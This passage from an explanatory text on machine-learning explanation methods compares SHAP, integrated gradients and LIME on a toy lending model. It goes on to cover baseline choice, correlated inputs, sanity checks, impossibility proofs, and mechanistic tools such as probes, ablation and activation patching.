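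φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have been added, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i.

The main argument for SHAP is a uniqueness proof. Shapley showed that only his rule has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total; a member who never changes the total gets nothing; members who always contribute equally get equal shares; and when two games are added together, each member's share is the sum of their shares in the two games. However, the proof applies only once someone has defined v(S). Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared several published definitions, found that they gave very different attributions, and concluded that this makes the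 uniqueness result meaningless.

SHAP agrees with integrated gradients here because of the model's form. The term −10T involves only T, so both methods assign all of it to T. T and A enter the hidden unit identically, and both go from 0 to 1, so any method that respects symmetry must split the unit's 30 points equally. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) notes that the methods also agree for multilinear functions, which are linear in each input when the others stay fixed.

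The two methods can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0,0) and a real input of (1,3). The first input is the smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to the real input, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. SHAP changes the inputs one at a time. The output stays at 0 until both have changed, and each input gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

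The contributions also depend on which output the analyst divides among the inputs. The bank's decision is a yes or a no, and whichever of the two problems is added first, the decision changes from yes to no only when the second is added. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, SHAP therefore gives −½ to each input, even though the applicant's short credit history lowered her score by more points than her address did.

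### Choosing the baseline

The same applicant gets quite different SHAP values from different baselines.

| Baseline | Its score | T | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0): neither problem | 70 | −25 | −15 |
| (1,1,0): short history only | 60 | 0 | −30 |
| (1,0,1): poor address only | 70 | −40 | 0 |
| (1,1,1): both, like her | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| All four in equal numbers | 57.5 | −16.25 | −11.25 |

The last row describes a population in which everyone has an adequate income, and T and A are independent and each equal 1 with probability 0.5. Its attributions are the averages of those in the four rows above. Merrick and Taly proved in *The Explanation Game* (2019) that this always holds when SHAP fills in absent inputs with values from randomly drawn members of the population.

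All of these rows are correct. The address accounts for all 30 points of the gap between the applicant and someone who also has a short history but lives across town. When she is compared with someone who has neither problem, the history accounts for more of the gap than the address. A bank that wanted to play down the address could compare her with people from her own area and truthfully report that it contributed nothing.

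The baseline should therefore follow from the question, and the explanation should state which baseline it uses. Merrick and Taly propose starting with an explicit contrast. In their example, a model trained on Lending Club data rejected a high-income borrower, predicting a default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants only, their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11. Merrick and Taly think the second comparison is better for a rejected borrower because it leaves out others the model rejected. On the lending model, comparing the refused applicant with only the three approved types in the table, in equal numbers, gives about −21.7 for T and −15 for A.

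An average attribution can also hide opposite effects. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals in a prediction of 210, but had the largest effect of any input in over 60 percent of the individual comparisons. It pushed the prediction up relative to some hours and down relative to others, and these effects mostly cancelled out in the average. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of the attributions before relying on their average.

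The baseline is one of several choices that shape an attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no method is free of assumptions. They ask researchers to report how they define an absent input, what they compare the input with, which path the method follows between the two, how large a neighbourhood it samples, and what rule it uses if it passes credit backwards through a network.

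### Access, cost, images and text

The methods differ in what they require from whoever holds the model.

| Method | Access needed | Model runs for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The network itself, to calculate slopes | One run forwards and one backwards |
| Integrated gradients | The same | Usually 20 to 300 such pairs |
| LIME | Inputs and outputs only | Often thousands |
| SHAP | Inputs and outputs only | 2ⁿ for n inputs and one baseline, or fewer with sampling |

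The first two methods do not work on a collection of decision trees, because its output changes in jumps and has no useful slope. LIME works on any model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a laptop to explain a prediction by a collection of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

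Exact SHAP needs only four runs for the two inputs that changed in the lending model, but thirty inputs would need more than a billion, so programs sample some of the orders instead. Alternatively, Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits a formula as LIME does, but with weights they derived so that the fit gives the Shapley values. Some kinds of model also have shortcuts. If a model is a plain weighted sum and the inputs are independent, the SHAP value of an input is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

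An image has too many pixels to treat each as a separate reason. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) calculated the gradient of a category's score with respect to every pixel, took the largest absolute value among the pixel's colour channels, and drew the results as a picture called a saliency map. The map is brightest where a small change would affect the score most. Although the network had learned only from labels for whole images, the maps showed where objects were well enough for the researchers to enter a contest for locating them. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, whose system had trained on locations.

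Integrated gradients on images usually start from a completely black picture as the baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues chose because it contains no objects. Any black pixel therefore matches the baseline and gets no credit, even if it belongs to the black cat that the network recognised. LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and makes copies with some patches greyed out. When Inception mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, the patches that counted most for "electric guitar" showed the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

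For text, LIME deletes words. Integrated gradients changes the input gradually from a baseline, which is impossible with words themselves but possible with their embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent them. The baseline can be an embedding of all zeros. No real word has that embedding, but Sundararajan and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers.

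Scoring inputs is harder for large language models, because the output is a long text instead of one score, and many companies let outsiders send prompts but not calculate slopes. Deleting parts of the prompt and generating the answer again many times is possible but takes a lot of computation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) instead collects a model's prompts and answers and trains a second network to predict which go together. It then uses the second network to train a third, which picks out the prompt sentences that most influenced a chosen sentence of the answer. This method needs no further calls to the original model, but its explanations depend on two more networks that are opaque themselves.

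### Inputs that go together

When the baseline is a population, SHAP has to fill in the inputs that have not joined yet, and there are two ways to do it. Independent filling-in draws them from the whole population, whatever the values of the inputs already present. Conditional filling-in draws them only from people who share those values. If S is the set of inputs present, the two definitions are:

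Independent: v(S) = E[F(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional: v(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S]

where E means the average over the population. They give the same answer if the inputs are unrelated to each other, but not if one of them is a proxy for another.

The population in the previous section, where black applicants lived in poor areas three times as often as white ones, can show the difference. Suppose the two groups are equally large, so the average score is 59, and the refused applicant is black. The analyst adds race to the list of inputs to explain, although the model never receives it.

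| Input | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | −15.5 | −16 |
| Address in a poor area | −13.5 | −11 |
| Race | 0 | −2 |

Both columns add up to −29, the difference between her score and the average. Under independent filling-in, her address, the proxy for race, keeps all its credit and race gets none, because changing race never changes the model's output. Conditional filling-in moves some of the address's credit to race. Black applicants are more likely to live in a poor area, so learning only that an applicant is black lowers the expected score from 59 to 56. A white applicant with an otherwise identical form would get +2 for race, although the model would also give him 30 points.

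Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional averages, but these are hard to calculate, so they used independent filling-in as a shortcut. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the shortcut is the right method. They reason that the inputs cause the output, and that one learns what a cause does by setting it to a value and leaving the others as they were. Whether address and race are correlated is a fact about the city, so it should not affect an explanation of what the program did.

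Conditional SHAP can give credit to inputs the model ignores and too little credit to inputs it uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements. The trained model used only three, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero values to the other seven as well. An auditor could wrongly conclude that a model like this uses a forbidden input. Merrick and Taly describe the opposite danger with an invented hiring model that accepts all men and no women. The men are usually good at lifting and the women never are, so conditional SHAP divides the credit for one man's acceptance equally between his sex and his lifting ability. This makes the model look less biased than it is.

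Another weakness of independent filling-in is that it can combine one applicant's age of 20 with another's thirty years of employment. The model's score for that combination may be meaningless because nothing like it occurred in training. Hama and colleagues prefer conditional methods partly for this reason. They also think anyone studying fairness would want a method that can give credit to a variable the model doesn't use, because such a method can detect redlining, the practice of using neighbourhood to exclude a racial group.

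Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the independent and conditional versions of SHAP depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and had imaginary applicants change their most important inputs to the average value, in the order each version ranked them. Following the independent version's ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. This was close to guaranteed, because the model was a weighted sum and the independent version ranks inputs by exactly how much such a change would alter that sum. In a second experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a drug so that only 40 of 1,000 genes affected the response, and the conditional version recovered more of the 40. A biologist searching for promising genes wants to find every gene associated with the response, whether or not a particular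 model used it.

In the mortgage lawsuit, the bank could present a SHAP value of zero for race, calculated with independent filling-in. This would add nothing to its original defence, because any model that never receives race would get the same value. A non-zero conditional value would show that race is associated with the scores in this population, which the approval rates already show. The independent value for address, together with evidence of who lives where, is more informative for the court.

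### Why people use attributions

Practitioners like these methods because they can keep their most accurate model and explain it afterwards. A hospital or bank needn't replace a working model with a simpler one, and LIME and SHAP can also explain whatever kind of model it adopts next. Attributions are also short enough to read, and they often help people notice mistakes that accuracy figures don't show.

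Ribeiro and colleagues studied a program that classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It correctly classified 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The program's accuracy was 57.3 percent on web pages about the two subjects, which had no such headers. People recruited online with no expertise in machine learning then read LIME's explanations and marked words to remove. After three rounds, averaging under four minutes each, the retrained programs did much better on the web pages.

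In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing which patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients on a chemistry network and noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions. They traced this to a design error in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds.

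In debugging, an attribution only has to suggest where to look. The engineer can delete the suspicious words, retrain the program and see whether it improves, so a misleading attribution wastes only a little time. The refused applicant can't test an attribution unless the bank lets her run the model herself. Günther and colleagues' proof about counterfactuals has a parallel for SHAP values on arbitrarily complex decision trees. They too consider such results a much smaller problem for debugging than for legal disputes.

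## Checking whether attribution scores mean anything

An attribution method returns a score for every input even if the model has learned nothing, and for a real model there are rarely correct scores to compare against. Auditors therefore test the scores indirectly, by changing something that should alter them, or something that shouldn't, and checking whether they change.

### Repeating the calculation

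The simplest check is to run the same method again. Exact SHAP always gives the same answer, but scores from LIME and most SHAP programs can vary between runs, because LIME samples altered copies of the input and those SHAP programs sample the orders in which inputs change. In the lending model, the refused applicant loses 10 points for her short credit history if it changes first and 40 if it changes second. A program that draws ten orders at random will be off by nearly 4 points on average, and in about 17 percent of runs it will wrongly give her address the larger penalty. With a hundred orders, that mistake happens in fewer than one run in a thousand.

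An auditor with enough access can also retrain the model and check whether the attributions change, since training starts from random weights and the same data could have produced a different network. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, trained 90 networks to read electrocardiograms, ten for each of nine diagnoses. The ten networks for each diagnosis differed only in their random starting point. The networks were accurate, but the parts of the heartbeat that the attributions highlighted varied a good deal. Most of the 12 attribution methods had an average correlation between 0.41 and 0.65 across the retrained networks, where 1 means identical maps. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the input, was the most consistent, at 0.82.

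Some of this instability is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves this for rankings of inputs by their overall importance in a model. Suppose two inputs are so closely related that retraining can change which one the model relies on more. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change too, so no ranking can be both faithful and stable unless it declares a tie. In the paper's example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, and over 20 retrainings SHAP can rank each of them as the main driver about half the time. The paper also reports unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

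Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models and reporting two inputs as tied when the average can't separate them. This suits someone who wants to know which inputs matter in the data. It is less suitable for the refused applicant, because one model produced her refusal and the average mostly reflects models that weren't used in that decision.

A score that changes on retraining may still be correct for each model. The formula without a hidden unit, 30 + 30I − 10T − 10A, makes the same decisions as the lending model. From the same baseline of an applicant with neither problem, it gives her −10 each for T and A instead of −25 and −15, and both sets of scores are correct for their own formulas. The bank can say what its model did without retraining it, but needs the retraining check before claiming that its data show credit history matters more than address.

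### Changing the baseline and comparing methods

The next check is to recalculate the scores with other reasonable baselines. In the previous section, changing the baseline reduced the penalty for the applicant's short history from 25 points to zero, so readers can't tell from a report with only one baseline how much the scores depend on it.

Worse, some baselines make an explanation depend on how the inputs are recorded. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a test that shifts the inputs and adjusts the model so that every output stays the same. The explanation should then stay the same too. Suppose the bank recorded an adequate income as 2 and an inadequate one as 1, instead of 1 and 0, and lowered the constant in its formula from 40 to 10. Every applicant would get the same score as before, but integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros would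 credit an adequate income with 60 points instead of 30, because zero would no longer stand for any real applicant.

Practitioners already compare attribution methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores were not comparable between methods. They were bothered when two methods differed on the top inputs, their order or their signs. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

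The researchers turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common:

Feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

If two methods each list five inputs and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.6. A stricter version counts only inputs in the same position on both lists. In one study, six methods tested on four datasets often disagreed. In the same study, 24 data scientists saw conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or said they did not know how to decide.

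Later work has made it clearer why the methods disagree. In the electrocardiogram study, two closely related methods had a correlation of 0.96, but correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low. The families measure different things, so we should expect their scores to differ.

Agreement between methods isn't strong evidence either. The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP all rank the refused applicant's short history above her address. But changing either one would have got her the loan, so the shared ranking doesn't mean her history was the more important reason for the refusal. Developers can also train a model so that different methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to do this, with a setting that controls how much they agree.

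### Scrambling the model

A method could pass all these checks and still have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output layer backwards, and comparing each new saliency map with the original. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that explained what it had learned should have changed completely.

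The gradient changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did GradCAM, which scores regions of a picture using the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no model or training. Anyone shown such a map of a bird would see the bird's outline and might well conclude that the network had based its decision on the bird.

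Integrated gradients came out in between, since the outline of the bird stayed visible but the positive and negative scores were scrambled almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's average slope by its distance from the baseline, whatever the weights are. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel scores zero, so the shape of the digit remains visible.

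These results are eight years old, and later researchers have qualified them. The outcome depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed on these images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) points out that the outcome also depends on how the tester draws the random weights. The measure of similarity matters too. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the built-in explanation of a medical image model looked almost unchanged after scrambling when measured by cosine similarity, a common measure, which was 0.963 out of 1. But only 10.9 percent of the image patches ranked in the top tenth stayed there, close to the 10 percent expected by chance.

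Better-designed versions of the test include controls. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's atmosphere, repeats the scrambling with five sets of random weights. It also compares the maps with the raw input to help reveal maps that mostly copy the input. Some newer methods still do badly on the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambled the last three layers of an image network and found that the maps from one method, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals.

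Passing the test is only weak evidence that the scores are right, since scores that depended on the weights in a completely wrong way would also pass. Failing is more serious for someone trying to find a fault in a trained model, because the map would look much the same with or without the fault.

### A task with nothing to find

Adebayo and colleagues also scrambled the training labels, so a network could memorise its examples but had no real pattern to learn. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, used a similar idea to test whether attribution methods for text are biased towards particular words or positions.

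Researchers made up sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks, assigned each sequence to one of two classes at random, and trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, to predict the class. Because the classes were random, the models did no better than chance on new sequences, and the item with the highest attribution score should have turned up about equally often in each of the 20 positions. With the plain gradient on ModernBERT, that item was at the very start far too often. With integrated gradients, its position varied more evenly, but it was a full stop more often than a comma. The researchers trained ten versions of each model, and chance alone could not explain the patterns for any combination of model, dataset and method.

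Some of these preferences may come from the models, since a network can accidentally learn to rely on a position during training. But the six methods gave different results for the same trained model, so at least some of the preferences came from the methods. The newer model was not reliably less biased than the old one. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased, both in this task and in the more realistic task of finding statements about causes in English text. This gives an auditor some reason to be suspicious of the method that differs most, although the evidence comes from only two models.

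### Removing the top-ranked inputs

In the last check, the auditor replaces the inputs with the highest scores and measures how much the model's output changes. If the model relies on those inputs, the output should change more than when the auditor replaces the same number of inputs at random.

Arends and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 1 percent of each heartbeat recording with values interpolated from neighbouring points, plus a little noise, and repeated this until they had replaced 30 percent. Network performance started above 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It fell to about 0.50 when they used SmoothGrad's scores and to about 0.75 with most other methods. With GradCAM it fell only to 0.92, so GradCAM had mostly highlighted parts of the heartbeat that had little effect on performance.

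SmoothGrad did best on both the retraining and removal tests. But when the same researchers scrambled the weights of a network that detects atrial fibrillation, the maps from three methods, including SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, still somewhat resembled the originals. The plain gradient had passed Adebayo and colleagues' test on photographs. An auditor's opinion of SmoothGrad could therefore have depended on which of these checks they ran.

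After inputs are removed, a network may perform worse only because the altered data, such as a heartbeat with interpolated stretches, resembles nothing in its training data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its tests. One alternative is to retrain the model without the top-ranked inputs, but Krishna and colleagues note that people who need explanations often don't have access to the model. The retrained model may also perform well by using inputs that the original ignored.

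Inputs can also be redundant. Suppose a lender deducts 30 points if an applicant has a short credit history, a poor address, or both. SHAP would give an applicant with both problems −15 for each. Changing only one would not affect her score, so an auditor who changed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

An input can have a large attribution score, and removing it can change the model's output, even if the input is unrelated to whether people repay loans. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical relation to the outcome but help a model by cancelling noise in another input. Suppose applicants' stated income includes a travel allowance that has no bearing on repayment, and the form also asks for the allowance separately. A good model would subtract the allowance from stated income. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients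 would give the allowance a negative score, and removing it would change the output, even though people with large allowances are no less likely to repay.

### Why a correct attribution can answer nothing

These checks test for faults in the scores. Two sets of proofs show that even correctly calculated scores can be unsuitable for the questions people use them to answer.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at some ordinary questions about a model's behaviour. The proof requires a fairly rich range of possible models, a condition neural networks easily meet. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of simpler ones,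 its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

A model with one input shows how this can happen. Suppose it scores applicants on income alone, and someone who earns £30,000 gets 40 points, while the baseline, an income of zero, gets 10. Any complete method must attribute +30 to her income, because the model has no other input. In one version of the model, the score rises steadily with income. In another, it climbs to 55 at £25,000 and is falling at £30,000. A small raise would increase her score in the first version and reduce it in the second, but the attribution is +30 in both. A rule that predicts the effect of a raise from the attribution alone would give the same answer for both versions, so it must be wrong about one of them. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

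She could settle the question by submitting a second application with an income of £31,000. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about the model, then querying it repeatedly to find out.

Günther and colleagues ask something more general, which is whether an explanation tells its recipient anything about how the model treats other people. They begin with all the models that she considers possible. Her own result rules out those that would have given her a different one. Call the remaining models F_predict. The explanation may rule out more, and F_explain is what is left after that. Now draw a random sample S of other applicants. The explanation is informative if

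Pr_S( F_explain|_S ⊊ F_predict|_S ) > 0

where F|_S means all the combinations of outputs that the models in F could give to the people in S. In words, there must be some chance of drawing a group for whom the explanation makes at least one combination of outputs impossible. This is a modest requirement, but it is stricter than faithfulness. An "explanation" that merely repeated the applicant's score would be perfectly faithful, and it would rule out nothing.

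The applicant who earns £30,000 and scores 40 learns that the gradient at her income is 2 points per £1,000. What she can infer from this about someone who earns £35,000 depends on what she already knows about the model.

| What she knows about the model | Possible scores at £35,000 before the explanation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| It is a straight line | any | 50 |
| It is a smooth curve | any | any |
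| Its slope stays between −3 and 3 | 25 to 55 | 25 to 55 |
| Also, its slope changes by at most 0.1 per £1,000 | 25 to 55 | 48.75 to 51.25 |

A smooth curve with no other restrictions can have a slope of 2 at her income of £30,000 and bend away immediately, so the gradient may not predict the output at other incomes. Limiting the slope doesn't fix this, because the slope could still change abruptly just beyond her income, which a limit on curvature would prevent.

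A counterfactual has a similar weakness. If she learns that the model would approve her at £40,000, she knows its decision for one more income, but an unrestricted smooth model could still refuse someone who earns £40,100. Here a limit on slope is enough, as long as the bank also reveals the new score. If the pass mark is 50, the score at £40,000 is 56, and the slope is never steeper than 3 points per £1,000, the model must approve everyone within £2,000 of that income. Even for an unrestricted model, a counterfactual is informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because everyone closer to her than that must get the same decision she did. The search programs people use in practice do not guarantee this.

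SHAP needs a different argument, because it also uses the model's scores for inputs far from the applicant's. With independent filling-in, it scores mixtures of the applicant and other people. Her SHAP values therefore depend only on the average score and on the scores of imaginary applicants who share at least one exact value with her. If the inputs vary continuously, a random sample of other people will share none. A decision tree with no limit on the number of questions can put each person in the sample in a separate tiny box and give them any score, without changing her SHAP values. A tree with at most K questions in a row has at most 2ᴷ possible outputs. A large enough sample can fix all of them, so the tree can't be adjusted to match her SHAP values as well.

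Collecting more explanations does not help, which is a problem for analysts who average SHAP values over many people to learn about a model as a whole. The proofs hold for any finite number of explanations, because a sufficiently complex model can match each one in a tiny region and behave arbitrarily everywhere else.

### Real models are not arbitrary

One reply is that banks do not use arbitrary functions. Every real tree has a limited depth, and training tends not to produce models that approve people at £40,000 and refuse them at £40,100. Günther and colleagues' definition also counts an explanation as uninformative if some possible model would behave differently, however unlikely anyone is to end up with that model. They leave a version based on probabilities to future work. The proofs also assume continuous inputs, so they don't cover the lending model, whose applicants often have the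 same values.

The reply is only partly convincing, because a limit helps only if it is tight and the recipient knows it. A decision tree with 30 successive splits can have more than a billion outputs, and the argument that relies on using them all up needs a sample larger than that. Günther and colleagues show that the gradient is uninformative even for straight lines with tiny wiggles added, too small to matter to anyone's score. They note that researchers have often found the gradients of ordinary image networks to be noisy, though their own proofs cover tabular data and don't extend to images or text.

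The reply does show that someone has to measure how well-behaved the model is. They don't have to measure the whole model, because Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative if it is known to be stable around the applicant. An auditor who can query the model can use the explanation to predict the scores at incomes of £29,000, £31,000 and £35,000, and compare the predictions with the model's actual scores. This test can't guarantee anything about the incomes in between, but it is good evidence about the changes the applicant is likely to care about.

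All of this applies to honest providers. A dishonest one can also build a model that makes harmful decisions but gives explanations that look harmless.

### What a trustworthy attribution report states

Sarpong and Commey give researchers a ten-item checklist of the choices behind an attribution, and Caraker and colleagues provide standard wording for disclosing that a ranking is unstable. Arends and colleagues want anyone who uses these methods in medicine to justify their choice of method and test it on the task in question. Günther and colleagues would add information about how simple or stable the model is. For the refused applicant, such a report might contain the following.

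| Entry | What the bank would write |
|---|---|
| Output explained | The score of 30. The yes-or-no decision would divide differently. |
| Method | SHAP, calculated exactly from both orders |
| Baseline | An applicant with the same income and neither problem, who scores 70 |
| Result | Short credit history −25, address in a poor area −15 |
| Another baseline | Compared with someone who also has a short history but lives elsewhere: history 0, address −30 |
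| Repetition | No sampling error. Another formula that makes the same decisions gives −10 and −10. |
| Removal | A longer history would raise the score to 70 and a different address to 60. Either would reverse the refusal. |
| Other applicants | The address costs 30 points with a short history and nothing with a long one |
| Not tested | Whether the address stands in for race, and whether the weights reflect real defaults |

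A bank with a large network could fill in the first four rows in minutes. The row on repetition might require training 25 more networks, and the row on other applicants might take thousands of queries and still be incomplete. The bank may reasonably not do all of this for every refusal, but it should then move the entries it skips to the last row.

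## Looking inside a neural network

For any given applicant, the lending model and the alternative network whose hidden unit adds points back produce the same score, but someone who can read and change the hidden unit can easily tell the two models apart. Researchers who do this kind of work, called mechanistic interpretability, try to describe the internal steps that turn an input into an output. Their methods range from detecting information inside a network to tracing a whole path through it.

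### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's hidden units. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs whose properties are already known, records the hidden values h₁ to hₙ, and looks for weights that make this sum positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent:

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs. If the probe does much better than guessing, the hidden units carry information about the property.

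The lending model has only one hidden unit, so the best probe for a poor address checks whether h is 1. It classifies six of the eight possible applicants correctly, and it does equally well for a short credit history. In the earlier population, it also predicts race somewhat better than guessing, with a balanced error rate of 40 percent. All three results are correct, but they don't show which of these properties, if any, h is there to detect.

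A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Suppose training had left the lending model with a spare hidden unit that copies A and has an outgoing weight of 0. A probe on that unit would detect a poor address perfectly, although the unit cannot affect anyone's score. An elaborate probe can also compute information that the network does not. If the probe had its own hidden units and received T and A, it could learn to compute their combination, and its success would be no evidence that the model computes it. Researchers often limit probes to a weighted sum for this reason.

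Some newer tools don't require researchers to choose a property in advance. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts a language model represents at its intermediate layers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe internal values in ordinary sentences, and another to reconstruct the values from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

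### Ablation

Ablation means switching off part of a model, or fixing its value, to see whether the output changes. If an auditor fixes h at 0 for the refused applicant, her score becomes 40 + 30 − 10 − 0 = 60, and she gets the loan. The refusal therefore depended on h. The same test on hidden unit g in the alternative network gives a different result.

| Applicant | Normal score in both networks | Original with h fixed at 0 | Alternative with g fixed at 0 |
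|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| (1,0,1) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| (1,1,0) | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| (1,1,1) | 30 | 60 | 30 |

In the alternative network, g is already 0 for the refused applicant, so fixing it at 0 changes nothing. She was refused because of the direct 40-point penalty for a short history, which nothing offset.

Ablation shows that h mattered to her refusal, but not what h detects. The unit responds only to a poor area together with a short history. Applicant (1,0,1) lives in a poor area, but h is 0 for him. If all the auditor's test cases had short histories, h would match the address every time, and the auditor could mistake it for a "poor area" unit. To name a unit correctly, an auditor therefore needs cases that leave it off as well as cases that switch it on.

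The result can also depend on the value that replaces the real one. Zero is a natural choice for h because h is 0 for most applicants. A unit in a large network may never be near 0, so researchers sometimes fix it at its average instead. If 40 percent of the bank's applicants had both problems, the average of h would be 0.4. Fixing h at 0.4 would give the refused applicant 60 − 12 = 48, and an auditor who looked only at the decision would conclude that h made no difference.

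### Swapping values between two runs

The auditor can take the replacement value from the model's run on another applicant instead of choosing one, a procedure often called activation patching. The auditor runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal value from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second output moves toward the first.

Another applicant has the same income and credit history as the refused applicant but lives outside a poor area. He scores 60, and his h is 0. Copying his h into the refused applicant's run raises her score to 60, and copying hers into his run lowers his to 30. For these two people, the whole effect of address on the score therefore passes through h.

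An applicant with neither problem scores 70 and also has an h of 0. Copying that value into the refused applicant's run raises her score only to 60. Of the 40-point difference between them, 30 points come through h and the other 10 come directly from credit history. The swap measures how much of the difference comes through each route, which no probe could do.

The choice of partner matters, as the choice of baseline did for attributions. Applicant (0,1,1) also has an h of 1, so copying his value would change nothing and might suggest that h was irrelevant. Swapping also creates states that the network never reaches by itself, such as an h of 0 for an applicant with a short history and a poor address. The lending model's formula still works in that state, but a large network might behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the question.

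### Why real networks are harder

The lending model's hidden unit does one job, and nothing else in the model does that job. Large networks often lack both properties.

Many hidden units respond to several things that seem unrelated. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a likely cause, called superposition, in which a network has to represent more concepts than it has units and spreads each concept over many of them. Two internal numbers are enough to show how this can work. Suppose a network represents three concepts as these pairs:

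Concept 1: (1, 0)

Concept 2: (−0.5, 0.87)

Concept 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the current pair by that concept's pair, number by number, and adds the results. If only one concept is present, its total is about 1 and the other two totals are −0.5. If two are present, their pairs add, so each has a total of about 0.5 and the absent one has −1. The scheme fails only when all three are present, because the pairs then cancel. A network can therefore represent extra concepts if few of them occur together.

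The first number changes for all three concepts, so no single name would fit it. Setting it to 0 would erase the first concept and weaken the other two. Each concept here corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of values across several units. The weights of a probe also define a direction.

Ablation has another problem, which is that other parts of a network may compensate for the missing one. Suppose the lending model had a later hidden unit:

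r = max(0, T + A − 1 − h)

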